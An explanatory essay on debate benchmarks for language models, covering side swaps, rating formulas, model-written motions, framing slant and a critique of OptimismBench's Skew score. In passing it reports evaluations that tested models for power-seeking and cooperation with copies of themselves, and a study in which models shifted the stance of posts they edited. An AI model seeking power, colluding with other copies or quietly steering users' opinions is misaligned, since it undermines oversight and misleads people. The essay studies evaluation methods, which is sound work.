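# Debate Motions Written by Language Models, and How Their Framing Can Bias a Benchmark

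## What a debate benchmark measures and what a motion does in it

A large language model is a computer program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in reply to text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. In a debate benchmark, two models argue opposite sides of a claim, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. After many debates, researchers rank the models by how often they won.

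A motion is the claim being debated. In competitive debating among people, it usually takes the form of a proposal to "the house". *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 2020 Cambridge tournament, which proposed that the house believes protest movements should bring religious figures and institutions into their opposition to authoritarian regimes. In such debates, "government" teams defend the motion and "opposition" teams attack it. In tests of language models, the defending side is often called PRO and the opposing side CON.

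The judge can be a person or another model. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had five people rate each of 100 debates between a model from Meta and experienced human debaters. Human judging is slow and expensive for thousands of debates, so large benchmarks tend to use models as judges too. Researchers also study how well models judge. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues compared model judges with human ones on more than 600 debate speeches.

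### The LLM Debate Benchmark

The June 2026 snapshot of Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark has 683 topics, and its ratings are based on 3,138 completed debates. Two models debate a motion over ten turns, and a panel of three models judges the debate. The two models then debate the same motion again with PRO and CON exchanged, which is called a side swap.

Those numbers work out to between four and five debates per topic, if Mazur spread the debates evenly. So one badly worded motion among the 683 can't change a model's rating by much, but a habit of wording that runs through hundreds of them could.

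The simplest score is the win rate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a paper on training models to debate, defines it as the fraction of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer. The paper averages this rate over both assignments of sides, because some answers may be easier to defend than others.

The main reason to swap sides is that a motion may favour one of them. Suppose a motion is so easy to defend that PRO nearly always wins. Model A argues PRO, wins, and looks like the better debater. In the return debate, model B argues PRO and also wins, so the models tie and the motion gives A no false advantage. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) add in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* that a judge may also favour whoever speaks first or last. The rules can favour a side too. In the debates in *Pretraining on the Test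 Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), PRO wins by default if the judge sees no clear winner after five rounds.

The results of Moniri and colleagues allow a rough check of how much side and speaking order matter in practice. Their models debated 25 topics, twice each, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, and a model took a topic only if it won both debates on it. When GPT-4 debated a copy of itself, each copy took two topics, and neither took the other 21. If each debate had been decided by a fair coin toss, about 12 or 13 topics should have had no winner, and 21 or more would come up about once in 2,200 tries. The more likely explanation is that many of these debates were decided by side and speaking order together, since the first speaker always had the same side. Any debates that the judge called a draw would also raise the count, so the figure is only suggestive. Two copies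 of one model have the same skill, but without the return debates, any advantage or disadvantage from the first copy's position would have looked like a difference in ability.

### From wins to ratings

If every model debates every other model equally often, win counts are enough to rank them. Cao and Zhao ranked eleven models this way, using 50 questions. Each model debated each of its ten opponents twice on every question, for a total of 1,000 debates per model. DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 wins and Mistral 7B last with 230.

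A benchmark that keeps adding models can rarely afford a full tournament, and then raw win rates mislead, because a model that met only weak opponents will have a high one. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every debater a single number, its skill, and the chance that debater i beats debater j depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

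P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill of i − skill of j)))

exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With a skill gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the stronger debater should win 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

In practice, the analyst starts with the results and looks for the skills that make them most probable. Only the gaps between skills affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every skill would change none of them, and a rating has no meaning apart from the field of debaters it came from. The formula can also compare models that never debated each other. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up to 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time.

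Debaters don't fit on a single scale like this if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Cao and Zhao looked for such loops across their 55 pairs of models and, with both roles combined, found one marginal case. That is good evidence for a single scale, but it comes from exam questions, where one side was defending the official answer. On open motions about politics or technology, a model might be strong on some subjects and weak on others, which a single number would not show.

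The formula has no term for the motion or the side, so any effect a motion has on a result is included in the skill estimates unless the tournament design cancels it. The side swap is meant to cancel this effect but only partly does.

### Skill is one thing and belief another

A researcher can use a list of motions to try to find out who debates better, which gives a ranking. The same list can also test what a model believes or favours, in which case the result is a level, such as the share of motions the model agrees with.

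The debaters' own views are supposed to be irrelevant to a ranking, since they argue whichever side they are given. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters' instructions make winning the primary objective and forbid a debater to concede or abandon its statement. A model that wins as CON on a motion about nuclear power has shown that it can argue against nuclear power, but it might still recommend nuclear power to a user who asks.

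A win also doesn't show that the winning side was right. In that experiment, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over 100 pairs of scientific and technical statements, and the judge had to find the true statement in each pair. *Investigación de la UBA*, an account of the work in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% after it. Model judges showed no general improvement, and some got worse. Moniri and colleagues concede that, with a weak judge, their own method rewards the model that convinces the judge it is more factual, whether or not it is. Three student volunteers who read 50 of their debates agreed with the judge's verdicts 81.3% of the time. So "debates better" means "persuades this judge more often", which may well be worth knowing about a chatbot.

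To measure a level, the researcher asks the model whether it agrees with each motion, with no opponent or judge. If the model agrees with 70 motions out of 100, that number might reflect the model, but it might equally reflect the motions, if whoever wrote them tended to choose claims that nearly everyone accepts. In a ranking, both debaters defend and attack each motion once, so the choice of motions affects them both. A count of agreements involves only one model, so there is no second debater to share that effect.

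Skill and opinion are harder to separate than this suggests. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) states its main finding in its title. If that holds generally, a debater's opinions affect its measured skill, and a list of motions that suits one model's opinions might inflate that model's score. The paper's own tournament had every debater argue both stances, so that no model could benefit from always getting the side it agreed with.

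### Why developers let models write the questions

Moniri and colleagues drew up their 25 debate topics by hand. They listed this as a limitation of their method because it would be hard to scale, and left automating it to future work.

The pressure to automate is older than debate benchmarks and began with ordinary ones. One reason Cao and Zhao give is saturation, which happens when models improve until nearly all of them score near the top and the test is no longer useful for comparing them. This is why GLUE, an early test of language understanding, gave way to SuperGLUE, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, gave way to MMLU-Pro. Another reason is contamination, which happens when the questions leak into a model's training data. To show how badly this can distort a score, Cao and Zhao trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on their test questions. Its accuracy rose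 from 50% to 82%, but it became worse at debating those same questions.

New questions would help with both problems, but the experts who write them are expensive. By Cao and Zhao's count, BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, took 450 authors at 132 institutions. Humanity's Last Exam took nearly 1,000 subject experts, and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took more than 60 mathematicians. Cao and Zhao instead kept the old questions and turned each into a debate, with PRO defending the official answer and CON defending an alternative that it had to invent.

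Having a model write the items goes further, since a model can produce new ones faster and more cheaply than a panel of experts. For example, the MIT Media Lab hosts a topic list in which rounds 96 to 115 are all labelled "generated". Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT 5.4 mini wrote them in rotation, on subjects ranging from cellphones in high schools to the upkeep of ageing factory equipment. Each round is a choice among five or six options, so it has no PRO and CON. All twenty are also labelled "No gold", where "gold" means a reference answer.

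When a model writes a mathematics problem, an expert can check the answer and throw the problem out if it is wrong, but no one can check a debate motion this way because a debatable question has no answer key. A motion can be grammatical, on topic and worth debating, and still be only one of several that the writer could have chosen. A model that writes motions or test questions is called a generator, and it makes this choice every time it writes a motion.

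### One issue, two motions

Take an invented case. A generator has to write a motion about delivery drones, and it writes:

*Over the next twenty years, delivery drones will do more good than harm to city life.*

It could as well have written:

*Over the next twenty years, delivery drones will do more harm than good to city life.*

The issue and the evidence are the same under both wordings, so a debater who knows a great deal about noise, traffic and accidents can use all of it in either case. Under the first wording, PRO argues the optimistic side, that a thing will turn out well or do more good than harm, and CON argues the pessimistic side. Under the second wording, they switch sides.

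Framing is the choice of which claim about an issue to put forward and how to word it. It includes the strength of the claim as well as its direction. "Delivery drones will transform city life for the better" is also hopeful, but it requires PRO to prove far more than that the good outweighs the harm, and a judge who takes the wording seriously will find against PRO more often. Wording the motion as a question does not remove the framing. One topic in Moniri and colleagues' paper is "Can alternative energy effectively replace fossil fuels?", where the hopeful answer is plainly yes. A question about whether fossil fuels will remain indispensable would raise much the same issue, but the hopeful answer would be no.

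Some motions have no obvious hopeful side. The Cambridge motion about religious figures in protest movements is hard to label because both teams want the protests to succeed and disagree about the means. The label fits motions that predict an outcome or weigh benefits against harms.

A single motion has to assert one thing or the other, so slant can only be judged across a whole set. Coin flips could easily make PRO the hopeful side in 52 motions out of 100. If PRO is the hopeful side in 80, the set is slanted, and in most of the set's debates the model assigned PRO will argue for optimism.

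## How a model writes a motion and where its preferences enter

When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three sets of multiple-choice questions for *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), it made B or C the correct answer about 80% of the time, where an even spread would give 50%. The placement is not a flaw in any single question, but a model that leans towards B and C when it is unsure would score better on such a test than it should. The experimenters easily corrected for this by asking every question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time.

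The generator picks a topic, decides which claim about it the PRO side will defend, and words the claim. A person or another program may then discard motions that look bad. A preference can enter at any of these steps without the generator writing anything false, and at most of them there is no simple way to correct it.

### From random tags to motions in syncIALO

DebateLab, a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has published the steps it used to generate *syncIALO*, a collection of synthetic debates. The group wanted a substitute for the debates on Kialo, a website where people map out arguments for and against a claim, because researchers may not use Kialo's data without permission. The main corpus contains 1,100 debates with roughly 616,000 claims. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote most of the text.

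For each debate, a program draws eight topic tags at random. The model writes a topic from the tags, which may be a question, and then writes the motion from the topic. To build a tree of arguments under the motion, it identifies the motion's unstated premises, writes twice as many pros and cons as it needs, and keeps the most salient ones. It repeats these steps for each new argument until the tree reaches a set depth.

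DebateLab@KIT draws the tags at random, and the model does everything from there to the finished motion. In its announcement of the corpus, *syncIAL🍏*, the group explains that the random draw is meant to make the topics and motions more diverse. The model also takes on a randomly drawn persona whenever it writes a candidate argument. DebateLab describes no persona for writing motions, so the motions are presumably written in the model's default voice.

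The checks DebateLab lists apply to the arguments, which the pipeline screens for duplicates. DebateLab lists no step in which a person reads the motions or anyone counts how often PRO has the hopeful side. This hardly matters for the group's main purpose, because it offers the corpus as raw material for argument-mapping exercises, and an argument map is just as useful whichever side is PRO. It would matter if someone used the 1,100 motions for a debate tournament.

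### Choosing a topic

Suppose the random draw includes the tags "education", "technology" and "children". The generator could write about AI tutors, cameras in classrooms, pupils who cheat with chatbots, or companies that sell pupils' data. A generator that favors topics about what technology can do for people would choose tutors more often than cameras. Someone reading its motions one by one would find nothing odd, because all four topics are real issues.

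Random tags limit how often a generator repeats a topic. It can't write 300 motions about tutoring if most of its tags are about farming or taxes. But a tag fixes only the subject area, so the generator can still favor motions about the opportunities in each area, or about the dangers.

Some evidence of how much topics matter comes from a different type of test. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, for which models wrote questions to test other models for traits such as a desire for power. A 2024 review, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, examined 24,500 questions from that work, covering 16 traits. People had written about a third of them, and an unreleased early version of Claude had written the rest. Each model-written question came from a separate request that included example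 questions, and in another request a model decided which answer showed the trait. Crowd workers then checked a sample.

The reviewers gave each model both the human-written and the model-written questions for each trait and compared the results. GPT-3.5's answers differed by 14 percentage points on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The differences were statistically significant for 14 of the 16 traits. The largest was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

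That last comparison may overstate the gap, because the reviewers also found that the answer keys for two traits, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, were inverted. If the 88% comes from an inverted key, the true figure is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13. But Haiku or GPT-3.5 also showed a gap of over 40 points on willingness to cooperate with other versions of itself, and the reviewers reported no inverted key for that trait.

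The reviewers then had newer models write replacement questions. The gap between human-written and model-written questions fell to 2 or 3 points, but only after the reviewers had extracted the topics of the human questions and told the generator to write about those. The newer models probably account for some of the drop, but a good part of the original gap seems to have come from the questions' topics.

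### Choosing the claim that PRO defends

Once the generator has settled on AI tutors, it still has to pick a claim. These four would all make reasonable debates:

- *AI tutors will raise standards in primary schools.*
- *AI tutors will widen the gap between rich and poor pupils.*
- *Every school should offer its pupils an AI tutor.*
- *Schools should not let children under ten use AI tutors.*

PRO defends a hopeful forecast in the first motion and a gloomy one in the second. The other two are proposals, one for adopting the technology and one for restricting it. A generator can produce any of the four without dishonesty, because writing a motion doesn't commit the writer to believing it. The first two are also compatible, since standards could rise for everyone and rise fastest for the rich. If a generator always writes hopeful forecasts, none of its motions need be false, but PRO will argue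 the optimistic side throughout the set.

People also choose whether PRO gets the hopeful or the gloomy side, so a hopeful motion doesn't show that a model wrote it. The motions listed in Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, include "It is time to welcome an A.I. Tutor in the classroom", from the New York Times, and "AI will lead to the decline of human creative arts", from a debating website. PRO has the hopeful side in the first and the gloomy side in the second.

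The instructions can also push the choice in one direction. In their request for power-seeking questions, Perez and colleagues first explained that the developers would like AI systems not to seek power beyond what their tasks need, and that such behaviour could be harmful. A request for motions might begin with the claim that schools must prepare for the risks of AI tutors. The generator would then probably write gloomy motions whatever its own preference, and the slant would come from the person who wrote the request.

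A trait, like a motion, also has to have a direction. One of the question sets from the 2022 project tests whether a model believes that AIs are *not* an existential threat to humanity. Agreement is therefore the hopeful answer, though the developers could as easily have named the set after the opposite belief. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still uses it, as one of 36 sets chosen from the project's 154.

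### Choosing the words

A stronger claim gives PRO more to prove, and a single word can change how strong the claim is. If the generator writes that AI tutors *could* improve children's reading, rather than that they *will*, PRO needs only a plausible account of how it might happen. Similarly, *for most children* requires more proof than *for some children*. A condition such as *when a teacher supervises them* can remove several of CON's best objections before the debate begins.

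When a motion makes a comparison, the choice of what to compare against affects how easy the motion is to defend. *AI tutors teach better than an overcrowded classroom* is much easier to defend than *AI tutors teach better than a good human tutor*. A generator could produce either motion on the quality of AI tutoring without being designed or prompted to favor a side.

Negation can hide which side is hopeful. PRO argues the hopeful side of *AI tutors will not weaken children's ability to concentrate*, even though the motion contains "not" and "weaken". A program that sorted motions by counting positive and negative words would probably misclassify it.

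The wording can also settle who wins when the evidence is thin, which is the question of the burden of proof. Compare these two motions:

*Schools should use AI tutors unless studies show that they do harm.*

*Schools should not use AI tutors until studies show that they do good.*

Suppose the studies so far are few and inconclusive. Under either wording, PRO can argue that this uncertainty is enough to win. PRO is hopeful in the first motion and cautious in the second, but it has the easier job in both. So a set of motions could give PRO the hopeful side exactly half the time and still favour PRO in every one.

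Some motions also contain one side's reasons. DebateLab's announcement includes two such claims from its corpus. One is that schools should restrict access to fan fiction and social media "to protect the integrity of education", and the other is that governments should pay families with children "to counteract declining population growth". Against the first, CON could accept the stated purpose and attack only the measure, or it could spend time disputing that fan fiction threatens education. The equivalent for AI tutors would be *Schools should use AI tutors to give every child the individual attention that children need.* Hardly anyone objects to individual attention, so the wording gives PRO a popular argument before the debate begins.

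A model's preferences can also enter through background notes. Most of the tournament motions that Tiwari and colleagues collected come with an "Info Slide" that explains the key terms. In a debate on AI tutors, a slide that mentions a successful trial would give the judge different expectations than one that mentions a failed trial, even if both slides are accurate.

Even the answer format can have unintended effects. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used questions from the 2022 project to study steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity meant to strengthen or weaken a trait. On questions that allowed only Yes or No, which answer stood for the trait often predicted how well the adjustment worked. The experiment didn't involve debates, but it is a reason to be careful about treating "Do you agree that AI tutors help?" and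 "Do you agree that AI tutors don't help?" as interchangeable.

### Filtering the results

A developer who has a model write a thousand motions will usually want to discard the bad ones, and a second model can do this cheaply. For example, in the 2024 review, GPT-4o mini graded each question from 1 to 10, giving low grades to questions that were nonsensical, irrelevant or had wrong answer keys, and high grades to those that described realistic situations. When the reviewers generated their own replacement questions, they discarded any graded below 7, which raised the average grade from 8.1 to 8.5.

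A filter like this removes broken items but probably leaves a slant in place. A hopeful motion about AI tutors and its gloomy counterpart are equally relevant, clear and realistic, so both could score 8. If 80% of the motions going in have a hopeful PRO side, about 80% of those coming out should too.

A filter might also add its own slant. A model asked whether a motion is fair and constructive might pass *AI tutors will help shy children* and reject *AI tutors will make children lonelier* as alarmist. The grades in the review may be biased in a similar way. The old model-written questions averaged 8.1, the sample questions written by Anthropic's researchers 7.5, and the questions written by crowd workers 7.2. The reviewers took this as a reason not to treat human questions as the standard, and they may be right, because they found plenty of faults in those too. But a grader biased toward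 model-written text would have produced the same order. The reviewers chose a grader from a different company than the generator to reduce this risk, which helps only to the extent that the two companies' models have different biases.

Human spot checks have limits too. The questions from 2022 went through them, and the reviewers still found questions that hinted at which answer to pick, questions repeated ten or more times, and the two inverted answer keys. Anyone who looks at the right item can see those faults. A slant is harder to catch, because a checker who judges twenty motions one at a time may find each one sensible even if the set as a whole is slanted.

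### How people set motions

The English-Speaking Union (ESU), a British charity, runs a debating contest for schools called the Schools' Mace. Its education team collects dozens of ideas for motions and refines them using questions listed in *How you can come up with great motions for debating*. The team asks whether young people will find the topic interesting, whether each side has enough to say, whether the motion is balanced, whether the sides are clearly distinct, and whether the motion adds variety.

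To check the balance, the setters list arguments for both sides and compare their strength and range. Range matters because a side with only economic arguments is at a disadvantage against one that can also use cultural and ethical arguments. For a motion on AI tutors, they might find that PRO could talk only about test results while CON could talk about privacy, loneliness, cost and teachers' jobs. They would then reword the motion or drop it.

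Variety is the only one of the five questions that requires setters to look at the rest of the list. ESU warns that debates become "samey" if every motion asks whether the government should do something, even when the subjects differ. Following this advice would reduce some of the repetition in a generator's motions, but it would not necessarily reveal that PRO had the hopeful side every time, because a list can vary in subject and grammar and still favor one side.

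Human organisers often let someone other than the writer choose the final motion. For the debate format described on the National Speech & Debate Association's *Lincoln-Douglas* page, a US wording committee assigns three topics to each two-month period, and the schools' debating advisors and students vote for one. Braver Angels' *Debate Resolution Bank*, a list of ready-made motions for community debates, tells organisers to "split test" every motion in their own community before using it, which presumably means checking that people there disagree about it. In syncIALO, the same model writes both the topic and the motion, without a vote.

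Researchers who build debating systems also do much of this work by hand. For *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) needed topics that a model could argue either way, but many existing ones were too one-sided, such as "It is wrong to destroy someone else's property". They filtered and edited existing collections down to about 200 topics, gathered roughly a thousand more, removed near-duplicates, and reworded the rest so that each had a clear side for and against. The final set had 710 topics. A model wrote arguments for these topics but did not choose the topics themselves.

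Wang and colleagues chose their motions more strictly. They gathered 52 from a debating website, the New York Times and earlier research, had two expert debaters rate how polarized each one was from 1 to 5, and kept the 13 that were less polarized. Two systems running on the model DeepSeek V3 debated seven of these in full before human audiences, twice per motion, swapping sides for the second debate. CON won both debates on three motions, and PRO won both on one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the audience followed its personal beliefs once both debaters were reasonably good. That may be so, but if coin tosses had decided the debates, one side would still have won both on about half the motions, or three to four out of seven. The result can't show whether their filter left the motions unbalanced.

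### Eight motions from the LLM Debate Benchmark

Lech Mazur's page for the LLM Debate Benchmark quotes eight motions in full. In six of them, the PRO side defends a rule, a restriction or redress for a wrong. In the other two, it defends a pessimistic factual claim, and none of the eight has it defend an optimistic forecast.

The table compares these with the two printed lists from ESU and from Wang and colleagues. A "proposal" here is any motion about what someone should do or be free to do. The other two columns count claims about how things are or will be.

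| List | Motions | Proposals | Hopeful claims | Gloomy claims | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESU, recent favourites | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, motions kept | 13 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mazur, motions printed in full | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

ESU's remaining motion regrets the romanticisation of motherhood. The two hopeful claims in the list from Wang and colleagues are that labour unions benefit economic growth and that a four-year degree still benefits young adults.

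Mazur picked the eight motions himself and doesn't state on the page whether a person or a model wrote them, so they can't show a generator's habits and are a poor guide to the other 675. Even a random draw of eight from a list in which a fifth of the motions were hopeful forecasts would have about a 17% chance of including none.

The motions lean in a way that "hopeful" and "gloomy" don't capture. Proposals make up about three quarters of both Mazur's eight motions and the 13 that Wang and colleagues kept. Some of the proposals from Wang and colleagues would add restrictions, such as a tax on fatty food and a ban on certain school books, while others would loosen them, such as abolishing the US debt ceiling and leaving artists free to borrow from other cultures. In Mazur's six proposals, PRO always argues for a rule, a restriction or redress.

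A set of motions can therefore be slanted in more than one way. A motion that schools should license AI tutors before pupils use them puts PRO on the side of regulation, but neither side is obviously the hopeful one, since someone enthusiastic about AI tutors might want licences so that parents will trust them. A set could be evenly split between hope and gloom and still have PRO argue for new rules in nearly every policy debate. Checking Mazur's eight motions only for optimism would reveal the two gloomy claims but miss the pattern in the other six.

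## Whether models lean towards the hopeful side

No one appears to have published a count of how often language models give PRO the hopeful side when they write motions. The evidence that models favour the hopeful side comes from related tasks, such as choosing between two positions that are already written, estimating probabilities, answering surveys and rewriting people's prose.

A model can lean towards the hopeful side in three ways. It might write hopeful motions more often than gloomy ones, so that when asked for a motion on AI tutors, it usually writes one claiming that they improve reading scores. It might pick the hopeful side when given both. Or it might overestimate the probability of good outcomes. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. A model could forecast that AI tutors will succeed and still write motions about their dangers, perhaps because its training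 data included many such motions. A model with very accurate forecasts could also write only hopeful motions if it had learned that users like them.

### Choosing between two positions

Debate benchmarks rarely reveal which side a model would pick, because the organisers assign the sides. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) came closest to testing this in *MillStone*, a benchmark of how easily arguments change a model's stance, because they first recorded each model's stance without any arguments. They took 107 issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that sets out both sides of contested questions, and had a model reword each question neutrally. For example, "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between the positions that such a diet is beneficial and that it is not. Five models then made each choice 90 times, under six prompts that varied the wording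 and the order of the positions.

All five models preferred the pro side on most issues, from 58% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chance could plausibly explain Gemini's result but not Llama's. The models also agreed in every trial that AI is beneficial for society.

That last result doesn't by itself show a preference for the hopeful side, because "pro" means the side that answers yes to ProCon's question. Yes is sometimes the hopeful answer, as with AI, but the models were also nearly unanimous that golf is a sport, which is neither hopeful nor gloomy. On the 21 issues where they agreed almost completely, they took the pro side 19 times, and the two exceptions were bans on school books and on pit bulls. They could disagree sharply on issues that did involve a hopeful forecast. Llama 3.1 8B mostly answered that hosting the Olympics benefits a city's economy, and Claude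 Opus 4 never did. Using these results to test for hope would require marking the hopeful side of each issue and dropping the issues that have none.

A model can also shift a position while editing someone else's text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. Classifiers scored each post from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models did broadly the same.

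Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A model that makes posts friendlier to both may simply be affirming whatever the post is about, and the change probably doesn't reflect a political preference. The classifiers compare a post with typical favourable and unfavourable posts written by people, so a warmer tone alone might also raise the score.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their own opinions on each topic, which gives a rare measurement of whether stated opinions carry over into writing. The correlation between the opinions and the direction of the edits was 0.41, so the opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in the edits (r² = 0.17). The models spoke well of atheism but edited posts against it. If motions behave like edits, a model's stated opinions would be a poor predictor of what it will write.

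### OptimismBench

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tests the forecasting claim with 60 short scenarios about topics such as exams, new shops, exercise routines and bus routes. In one, a university student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar than others. The model estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that the student passes. In a separate request with the same scenario, it estimates the probability that the student does not pass.

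The two questions form an inverted pair, which means two versions of one item that assert opposite things in otherwise matching words. One of the two outcomes has to happen, so the answers should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama turn any departure from 100 into a score that they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The term in brackets is the chance of success implied by the model's answer about failure. If a model gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, the second answer implies a 50% chance of passing, and the Skew is 60 − 50 = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic, and average the scores over all scenarios.

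The test covered 16 models from eight companies, with five to ten runs per question. Fourteen models scored as optimistic. Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash had the highest score, +16.6, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, both at +13.1. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro +4.2. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), scored as pessimistic. All 16 scores were too far from zero to be due to chance.

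The scores are also stable. Sonnet's score stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 across six languages, and changing the amount of randomness in a model's answers moved its score by less than a point. When a scenario stated the probability, for instance that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants, the models repeated that figure and the Skew was zero. So the models can do the subtraction, and the departures from 100 appear only when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

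### What Skew measures

Without the brackets, the formula is simpler:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Skew is based on the sum of the two answers, so swapping them does not change it. In the example from Cho and Koshiyama's abstract, a model gives success 70% and failure 15%, which is a Skew of −15. A model that gives success 15% and failure 70% has the same Skew. The benchmark labels both models pessimistic, although most people would call the first hopeful and the second gloomy.

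The same thing happens with real answers. Cho and Koshiyama print one pair of answers from GPT-5.4, which gave the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. They describe this response, which has a Skew of −8, as pessimistic, although the stated chance of passing is more than three times the stated chance of not passing.

A little algebra shows what has gone wrong. Let T be the true chance of success in a scenario. Suppose the model has a hopeful tilt of H points, which it adds to success and takes from failure, and also adds Y points to whichever outcome the question names. Its two answers are then:

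P(success) = T + H + Y

P(failure) = 100 − T − H + Y

Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 leaves 2Y, because the hopeful tilt and the true chance both cancel out. A model that answers 90 and 10 on an even bet therefore has a Skew of zero, even though it is very hopeful. A model that answers 35 and 75 on the same bet is gloomy, but its Skew of +10 means it is labelled "optimistic".

Y is a form of yes-bias, a tendency to endorse any claim put to the model, including two claims that contradict each other. A positive Skew shows that a model's judgment of a scenario depends on which outcome the question asks about. The model rates the student as more likely to pass when asked about passing than when asked about not passing, but it also rates the student as more likely to fail when asked about failing, so a positive Skew can't by itself be evidence of hope.

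Cho and Koshiyama write that their design separates optimism from flattery and from a tendency to agree. To check for flattery, they varied whether the scenario concerned a stranger, the user or the user's friend. This changed the estimates by less than two points, so flattery is unlikely to explain them. But a model can give too high an estimate for whatever the question names without flattering anyone, and this check would not detect that.

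Models may not lean towards yes on every task. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged the sentiment of texts, either on a continuous scale or by choosing one of two answers. They judged 39.9% of texts positive on the scale and 24.6% with two answers, and the fitted biases were towards both "negative" and "no". On the continuous scale, the models showed no consistent bias relative to human judges. OptimismBench uses a scale from 0 to 100, so its scores may not apply to a judge that must declare either PRO or CON the winner.

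### The separate answers for success and failure

We have to look for a hopeful tilt in the difference between the two answers. Subtracting P(failure) from P(success) gives 2T + 2H − 100, where T is the true chance of success and H is the hopeful tilt. This cancels the yes-bias but leaves the tilt combined with the true chance.

The appendix to OptimismBench gives separate averages from a smaller run of the test for six of the models. Cho and Koshiyama report them as distances from 50, and the table below converts them back into probabilities.

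| Model | Mean P(success) | Mean P(failure) | Success minus failure | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | +13.1 | optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | +9.7 | optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | +6.1 | optimistic |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | +5.0 | optimistic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | +3.8 | optimistic |
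| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | −7.7 | pessimistic |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured failure by a wider margin than Sonnet, the only "pessimistic" model in the table. Cho and Koshiyama describe the positive scores of Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro as moderate optimism, but those scores come entirely from high estimates of failure.

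They come close to the objection themselves when they note that GPT-5.4-mini rates both outcomes above 50 and that its score reflects "joint inflation" of the two answers "rather than directional optimism". The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.4, whose averages are also both above 50, but they keep the optimistic label for both models.

The averages still don't show whether any of the six models is too hopeful, because nobody knows how often the invented students pass or the invented shops make a profit. The success rate implied by each model's two answers averages between 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51% for Gemini 3 Flash. All six would be too hopeful if the true rate were 40%, and too gloomy if it were 60%. Cho and Koshiyama measure from 50%, which they treat as the natural answer for someone who knows nothing, and conclude that Sonnet underrates good outcomes and is nearly right about bad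 ones. That follows only if the true average is close to 50%, and they did not design the scenarios to make it so.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Every model received the same scenarios, so the unknown true chances cancel out when one model's figure is subtracted from another's. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash's figure is about five percentage points more hopeful than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The appendix has no such figures for the models from Zhipu, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which include several of the highest scorers.

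Cho and Koshiyama also tried to correct the bias with a warning. They told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to compensate. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they count as removing about a third of its Skew of +10.0. But Skew can't measure the change they asked for. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its success estimates and raise its failure estimates by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. The 49.5 is also hard to interpret, since it matches neither of GPT-5.4's averages in the table. If it covers both kinds of question, the fall in the mean removes about 7 of the 10 points of Skew.

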